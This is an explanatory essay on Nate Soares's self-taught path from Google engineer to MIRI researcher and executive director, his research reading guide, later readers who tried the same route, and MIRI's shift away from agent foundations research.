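MIRI invited Soares to the workshop for its first two days, with the option of staying longer if things went well, which they did. In January 2014 MIRI made him a research associate. A commenter on *The mechanics of my recent productivity* explained that this means "unpaid research collaborator", and expected that people MIRI eventually hired would usually spend some time as associates first. Soares kept his job at Google and kept donating to MIRI, as he had since about the time he started studying.

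In his case it took less than three months. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) reported on 18 March that the institute had recently hired four researchers, two of them for Friendly AI. Soares started full-time on 1 April. About a year after his January post, he reported having written twelve papers, nine as primary author. The total probably includes short technical reports. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), for instance, adapts a proof that he and Fallenstein had already published to agents in a world described by a diagram of causes and effects. He became executive director on 1 June 2015, less than 22 months after he started the first textbook.

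### Study, background and luck with the employer

Studying clearly contributed to this. Soares had never formally studied logic before that August, but by December he could contribute to a workshop about it. The two MIRI papers he had summarised, on probabilistic logic and on tiling agents, matched the workshop's two themes. He had also begun to go beyond summary. In his walkthrough of the tiling agents paper, he suggested a variant of one of its systems, which someone who had only memorised the paper would not have done. He later added that the variant fails because of Löb's theorem.

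His contribution is harder to measure. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* he described it as "helping Benja discover" the monster, which is named after Fallenstein, who therefore gets the main credit. Soares wrote the report, which required understanding the idea well but not coming up with it. He also began those eighteen weeks with a computer science degree, years of programming experience and an early talent for mathematics.

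The reviews probably helped Soares more in getting the invitation than in learning the mathematics. He wrote that he had "successfully signaled" his competence and drive to the right people, and that this played a part in his success. Someone who had read the same books in private could have known just as much in December and still been unknown to MIRI. The reviews had let MIRI's executive director watch him work through difficult material for three months, which most job applicants can't offer.

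MIRI was also unusually open to such a person. Of the 35 researchers who came to its workshops in 2013, only 15 had a PhD, and MIRI described most participants as graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. The research was partly meant to find people. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, recorded in October 2013, Holden Karnofsky suggested that MIRI was trying both to do useful work and to attract the right community, and Yudkowsky replied, "I guess so." Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares said that MIRI had a three-person research team and was short of talent, not money.

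So the studying was probably necessary, but it explains the workshop result better than it explains the appointments. A large university department would have been much less likely to promote someone from unpaid collaborator to director in a year and a half, whatever that person had read.

### The research guide

After joining MIRI, Soares replaced Helm's course list, which he had followed himself, with a research guide. The course list covered subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI, while the guide covers what a reader needs to understand the problems MIRI was working on. It begins with set theory, computation, logic and probability, then branches into topics such as tiling agents, decision theory and corrigibility (making an AI cooperate when people want to correct it or shut it down). Unlike the course list, it gives papers for each topic in a sensible reading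 order. The guide lists Fallenstein's more elegant sequence as one of MIRI's favoured partial solutions, and "Fallenstein's Monster" as extra reading for people who are "really excited" about tiling agents.

The guide also describes a route to a job. It advises readers to study the material, attend a few MIRIx workshops (local events), then go to one or two of MIRI's own and show that they can contribute. Soares had taken a similar route himself, without the local events. He told readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and to skip what they knew and replace books they disliked.

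Machine learning, algorithms, functional programming, numerical analysis, and quantum and parallel computing had disappeared. The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* was also missing at first. One reader, who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, took this as proof that MIRI had lost touch with the field. He called himself "MIRI's nightmare scenario" and said he followed its work but found it "absolutely without value and irrelevant to me".

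He was rude, but his argument had some merit. Every real program makes simplifications, he wrote, and a safety theory is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions. He compared the problem to searching for a path with ten choices at each of six steps. Searching from the start means examining about a million paths, while searching from both ends and meeting in the middle means examining about two thousand. He thought MIRI should likewise study buildable designs and abstract theory together. He also thought dangerous AI might be only 5 to 20 years away, and wanted more work on confining it.

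Soares replied that MIRI was not yet searching for a design, because nobody could say precisely what a "friendly" one would be. He compared its work to Claude Shannon's in 1950, when Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. Shannon did not need the programming tricks of the day, and nobody could build a machine to beat the world champion until long afterward. Soares agreed that practical knowledge would become crucial later. He estimated that general AI would arrive in 5 to 150 years, with a mean of around 50. He was open to adding the textbook, and it soon appeared near the bottom of the guide.

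Another reader, Kaj Sotala, pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Shannon knew the rules of chess, but MIRI was building its theory on assumptions about what an ideal agent is like. If practical AI research showed that those assumptions were wrong, people who ignored it could spend years on a theory of the wrong thing. Soares answered that Shannon had needed to know chess but not the programming languages of 1950, and that for MIRI's purposes modern AI was more like those languages than like chess. He said he supported other approaches, but MIRI had only three researchers.

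When the same worry came up in June 2015, Soares argued that good foundations were worth having even if they brought advanced AI closer. He would rather have advanced AI in ten years, built on a decade of theory, than in twenty years, made from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". This is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't resolve Sotala's concern, because the theory also has to fit the machines people end up building. Over the next decade, the most capable of those machines came from machine learning.

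## People who tried the same path, 2014 to 2026

Four people wrote on LessWrong about copying Soares, or at least setting out to, and all four also used one of MIRI's reading lists. Two borrowed something from the essay, and the other two followed his book reviews or the January 2014 account instead. This makes sense because the essay is about getting unstuck, and someone who hasn't started yet is more likely to want a list of books and an idea of how many hours to study.

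The clearest use of the essay is in *Is anyone interested in joining a study group*, a post by a longtime reader of the forum who was working through the course list. The reader wanted to "pair up", as Soares had advised, in a group whose members would each read roughly a book a month and report their progress to each other twice a day. Soares had mainly wanted someone to catch his mistakes, whereas this reader's priority was commitment. Because the post is a call for members, it shows that the advice appealed to someone but doesn't show whether it worked.

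David, a software developer with about two months of university mathematics, planned to review every book in the research guide "by way of inspiration from how Nate did it". He began with *Naïve Set Theory*, which Soares had recommended as a first step, but found it too hard. He spent at least as much time on Wikipedia and Mathematics Stack Exchange as on the book, and twice put it down to finish another one. He put off the exercises until he could learn how to write proofs. He thought the guide needed a gentler introduction to set theory. Unlike David, Soares had already studied real analysis and a good deal of discrete mathematics before reading the book.

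Two people who replied to David had also read the book. One remembered little from a first reading and did better with a longer, easier textbook by Herbert Enderton. The other had finished the book four months earlier and was increasingly glad to have read it because the ideas kept coming up elsewhere, which may be why this reader remembered them.

### Eighty days in 2018

A recent computer engineering graduate who posts as elriggs announced a more ambitious attempt in *Saving the world in 80 days* (elriggs, 2018). He said he was inspired by Soares's "productivity sprint", which fits the January 2014 account rather than the essay. He had already tried three intensive periods, one of which had failed. This time he planned all 16 of his waking hours each day, and he later told a reader how it had gone.

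| Activity | Planned hours a day | Actual hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics textbook | 3 | 0 to 3, depending on when he woke up |
| TensorFlow (software for machine learning) | 2 | Dropped after the first week |
| AI safety reading | 1 | 1 to 3, then dropped halfway through |
| Meditation | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Paid work | 4 | About 9 |

Six hours of study a day for 80 days would have given him 480 hours, almost exactly Soares's total, in two-thirds of the time. But his job took 2.2 times as long as he had predicted, which used up nearly five of those six hours. The midpoints of the ranges in the table give a little over 200 hours of study, plus whatever he added on free weekends. Halfway through, he also moved house, lost a friend and went through several other upheavals at once.

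By the end, elriggs had worked on *How to Prove It*, read the four chapters of E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* that MIRI's guide suggested, and reached chapter 5 of Terence Tao's *Analysis I*. He had abandoned *Linear Algebra Done Right* in chapter 4 and blamed himself for skipping the exercises. He felt that his mind had expanded more than in any semester of college, though he was a little embarrassed at how much he hadn't done. He also thought he could now get through a subject a month, which was optimistic, since he had finished at most one whole book in 80 days. He did learn something about his main question, which was how hard he could push himself without burning out.

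A reader had warned him at the start. The reader had once promised to study 14 hours a day for the two weeks before an exam, or else give a friend €100 and a favourite sweatshirt. They kept to the schedule but fell ill two days before the exam, failed it, and felt they had learned nothing useful.

Another reader was discouraged when he compared himself with Soares. He timed his study with a clock that he stopped at every break. On his best days he managed six or seven hours, and he wondered whether someone who kept that up for months was human. Then he read Soares's remark about spending only around 30% of his study time studying, and the gap looked much smaller. He overcorrected, since the 30% figure was the worst case for *Model Theory*, but anyone who takes Soares's weekly total as a target should still allow for breaks.

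### Alex Turner's textbooks

The best-documented follower is Alex Turner, a graduate student who posts as TurnTrout. He started on the research guide in early 2018, also with *Naïve Set Theory*, and finished the book in just over a week alongside his courses. His review describes the kind of slip the essay is about. In set theory a function is only a set of ordered pairs, so the function that squares 1, 2 and 3 is the set {(1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9)}. Turner, thinking like a programmer, spent an hour trying to work out how a function could look up its values efficiently, when it doesn't look anything up. He recalled Soares's warning that skipping one word a few chapters back can waste hours, and suspected at the time that he had done just that, but he still couldn't stop thinking of functions the wrong way.

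Turner knew about the problem and still had it, which gives some support to Soares's view that the remedy is another person. Turner drew the same conclusion and said he was open to working through the guide with others. He had no mathematics degree, and he worried that without teachers he might reach a MIRIx workshop and discover that his standards of proof had been too low. As a check, he sketched each proof in his head before reading the author's version, and sometimes found that his sketch was not rigorous enough. He spent three hours staring at Zorn's lemma and only understood the proof on the bus home after a day of classes.

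More reviews followed. The list in TurnTrout's *Becoming Stronger* has eight textbooks up to and including *Computability and Logic*. Only that book and *Naïve Set Theory* were also among Soares's seven. The other six cover artificial intelligence, linear algebra, statistics, real analysis (two volumes) and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Turner therefore studied the probability and machine learning that Soares had left out, and skipped the model theory on which Soares had spent so much effort.

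### What Turner forgot

For the first few months Turner read about a textbook a month and loved it. Then he injured his wrists, became somewhat depressed and read less. For two years he assumed the injury was why his enthusiasm had faded. In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, written in early 2021, he instead attributed it to how little he retained. He had been doing dozens of exercises and thinking hard about every definition, but was still "not really durably remembering 95% of the content". Four months after reading a third of a graph theory book, he could barely recall what had been new to him. In early 2020 he failed an interview because he couldn't do a school-level integral, although he had revised calculus the previous spring.

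The 95% is an impression, and it covers only definitions and theorems. He thought he could still read and write proofs, and he remained fluent in real analysis because he used it in his research. Even with these limits, his experience is the best available evidence on long-term retention, which Soares had checked only after a few weeks. It supports the reader who had objected that hard books are soon forgotten.

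Turner's main remedy was spaced repetition with Anki, a flashcard program. Anki shows a card again after a short gap and lengthens the gap each time the learner answers correctly. If the gap starts at one day and doubles, a card made today comes up after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 days, which is eight times in the first year. Someone who adds ten cards every day has 50 reviews a day after a month, 80 after a year and 90 after two years. Turner described the daily workload as constant, but in this example it grows very slowly. At his average of about 16 seconds a card, 80 reviews would take about 21 minutes. Forgotten cards add to this because they start again with a short gap.

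Turner had been forgetting facts, and the method combines self-testing with spacing, the two techniques with the best record for learning them. He knew that memorised definitions are not enough, so he also made cards with short proofs and with examples small enough to work out in his head. He rewrote any card he got wrong more than four times in its first week.

When Soares made these recommendations, he had been using Anki for mathematics for only 71 days. He had forgotten graph theory in four months, so 71 days was too short to show whether he would retain the new material. His older evidence came from college, where he had used Anki to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days. Anki seems worth using for anyone who wants to remember a textbook next year, but less necessary for someone who, like Soares in 2013, will use the material almost at once.

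Turner's other advice goes against how Soares had worked. Turner recommended studying several subjects in parallel, not one book after another, so that the reader has time to absorb an idea before the book builds on it. He also advised against finishing books, arguing that a truly important concept will turn up again elsewhere, and admitted that he had finished them partly because it looked good on a résumé.

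Above all, Turner told people to start with easier books. Someone who takes up quantum mechanics without linear algebra has to learn the algebra, the physical postulates and the connection to the real world all at once. An easy physics book covers the connection to the real world first, so the reader is confused about only one thing at a time. Turner had known this advice in 2018 but hadn't applied it. He thought these lessons together might have doubled what he got from his studies.

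### Catching up

By 2022 Turner had a more basic regret about his PhD, that he had spent time "catching up" with other thinkers. He had wanted to know as much as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, and felt in debt until he did. So he studied analysis, geometry and topology. A list of prerequisites also gave him a clear next step, without which he would have felt adrift.

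Meanwhile, Turner avoided harder questions. In 2019 Daniel Filan, a fellow researcher, suggested that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue what people intend). Turner felt unready and preferred to read more papers. He later called this a rationalisation, because nobody feels ready to do that. He also thought he had spent too long on comfortable problems that produced neat theorems.

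This is a stronger criticism of the reading-list route than the problem of forgetting. A learner can fix forgetting with flashcards, but flashcards make it even easier to keep studying and never start on the research problem. One researcher who replied to Turner added that Soares had once said that learning a lot of physics hadn't helped his research much. Soares did move from studying to research in 2013, perhaps because MIRI's workshop gave him a deadline and a specific problem.

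Turner did not regret the mathematics itself, and his career seems to have gone well. He finished his dissertation, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected two of his papers as spotlights. He was proudest of his work on why agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, a puzzle he had turned into theorems. In 2022 he was about to start as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. But he had been a doctoral student throughout, he had found an advisor who let him work on AI safety, and the books led him to an academic career. His case is therefore weak evidence of what the same books would do for someone studying alone after work.

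### Who writes it up

These four people are a small and skewed sample, because someone who gives up on Halmos in chapter three has little reason to post about it. Even David and elriggs, who reported problems, are probably more persistent than most, since they got far enough to have something to report. A commenter on elriggs's announcement described writing a similar plan every month or so and giving up after a week each time. There may be many more people like that commenter than like Turner, but nobody has counted them.

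People also announce their study plans publicly before they have results. The only record of the study group is its announcement, and David's series consists of a plan and one review. Readers who start with Soares's quick success will overestimate how often this path works unless they account for the people who never reported how it went.

### Would MIRI have hired him in 2019?

In 2019 a LessWrong user asked what would have happened to a Nate Soares who had discovered the site that year. The user had found no new mathematicians hired since mid-2017 in MIRI's public announcements. The user counted as a mathematician anyone who had published on agent foundations, which was by then the name for MIRI's research on idealised reasoning. The count could have missed people, because MIRI no longer published much of its work. The user conceded that Soares might be an outlier, but chose him because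 he had documented his path so openly.

MIRI had stopped holding the research workshops that had brought Soares in, and it now kept results private by default, so a newcomer had far less to summarise in public than Soares had in 2013. MIRI also wanted engineers for a new research programme. It had more money than before, so lack of money didn't explain these changes. The user thought that demand had fallen, since the growth of AI safety had probably increased the supply of candidates.

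One person who answered had a background similar to Soares's and found Soares's story in 2018. He concluded that MIRI was "full" and decided to get a mathematics degree.

MIRI's own advice supports this reading. In a March 2019 update at the top of Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, MIRI advised programmers to apply for engineering jobs and AI risk workshops, neither of which required familiarity with its research. The mathematics had become optional for programmers, the people MIRI most wanted. For those still interested in agent foundations, MIRI quoted its researcher Scott Garrabrant, who had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later ones much less so. By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less and had stopped the AI risk workshops.

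A MIRI researcher who joined in 2015 said he had read almost none of the books on the reading list. He advised anyone who planned to study for two years and then ask MIRI for a job to talk to someone there before starting.

*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a LessWrong post from about January 2022, also considers what happens to people who fail. Someone who studies machine learning for safety work and doesn't find a safety job can take a well-paid one in industry, but someone who studies agent foundations has no such fallback. The post estimates that a newcomer needs 3 to 12 months of savings. It also points out that the field has no equivalent of getting a paper accepted, so outsiders have trouble proving themselves.

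In the comments, one researcher argued that these obstacles are inherent to the subject, because nobody yet knows which skills or concepts it needs and so nobody can write the right syllabus. MIRI's internships and workshops had produced few new theorists. He thought a training programme that spared people the work of finding their own way would select the wrong people. The post's author replied that the existing system also selects for people who have savings or happen to live near San Francisco. Both are probably right, in which case no reading list could reliably produce people like Soares.

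### MIRI leaves the field

MIRI, the employer Soares's route led to, then gave up on the research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. After two years of looking for alternatives, MIRI decided that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and that governments might be persuadable. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) describes public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority. Soares had moved from chief executive to president, and Malo Bourgon, previously the chief operating officer, had become chief executive.

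The Agent Foundations team, which Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), the two had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI praised the team's work and considered keeping it on in some other form. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* still thought the team had been "a slam dunk at the time". So the objection was mostly to the timing. In 2014 Soares had estimated that general AI was, on average, around 50 years away, which would allow time for a decade of theory. By October 2026 he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left, and Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he had stopped saving for retirement.

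He was still MIRI's president then. He and Yudkowsky had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller on which MIRI (2025) centred its efforts that year to warn about superintelligent AI. By 2023 both men thought that people should not try to solve alignment at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. Someone who followed his 2013 example in 2026 would therefore be preparing for work he no longer recommends.

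### Learning agent foundations now

Research on the subject has continued since MIRI stopped supporting it, but with less secure funding. Abram Demski, who lost his post when the team closed, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that the closure and the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. In August he still had no funding. He kept working, and with two others he wrote the 2025 paper on tiling agents that reason with probabilities. Since even an established researcher had this much trouble, a self-taught beginner can't count on a salary.

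Teaching has improved more than funding. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel run the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time alignment course held in person every second month. It is for students who are already strong in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, so it begins about where Soares's textbooks left off. Lang and colleagues publicly released their lecture notes and exercises in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*. The exercises come with solutions, so someone working alone can check an answer without explaining the problem to strangers. People who want to choose their own reading can use *Self-study*, a directory of AI safety courses and reading lists that includes a guide to agent foundations.
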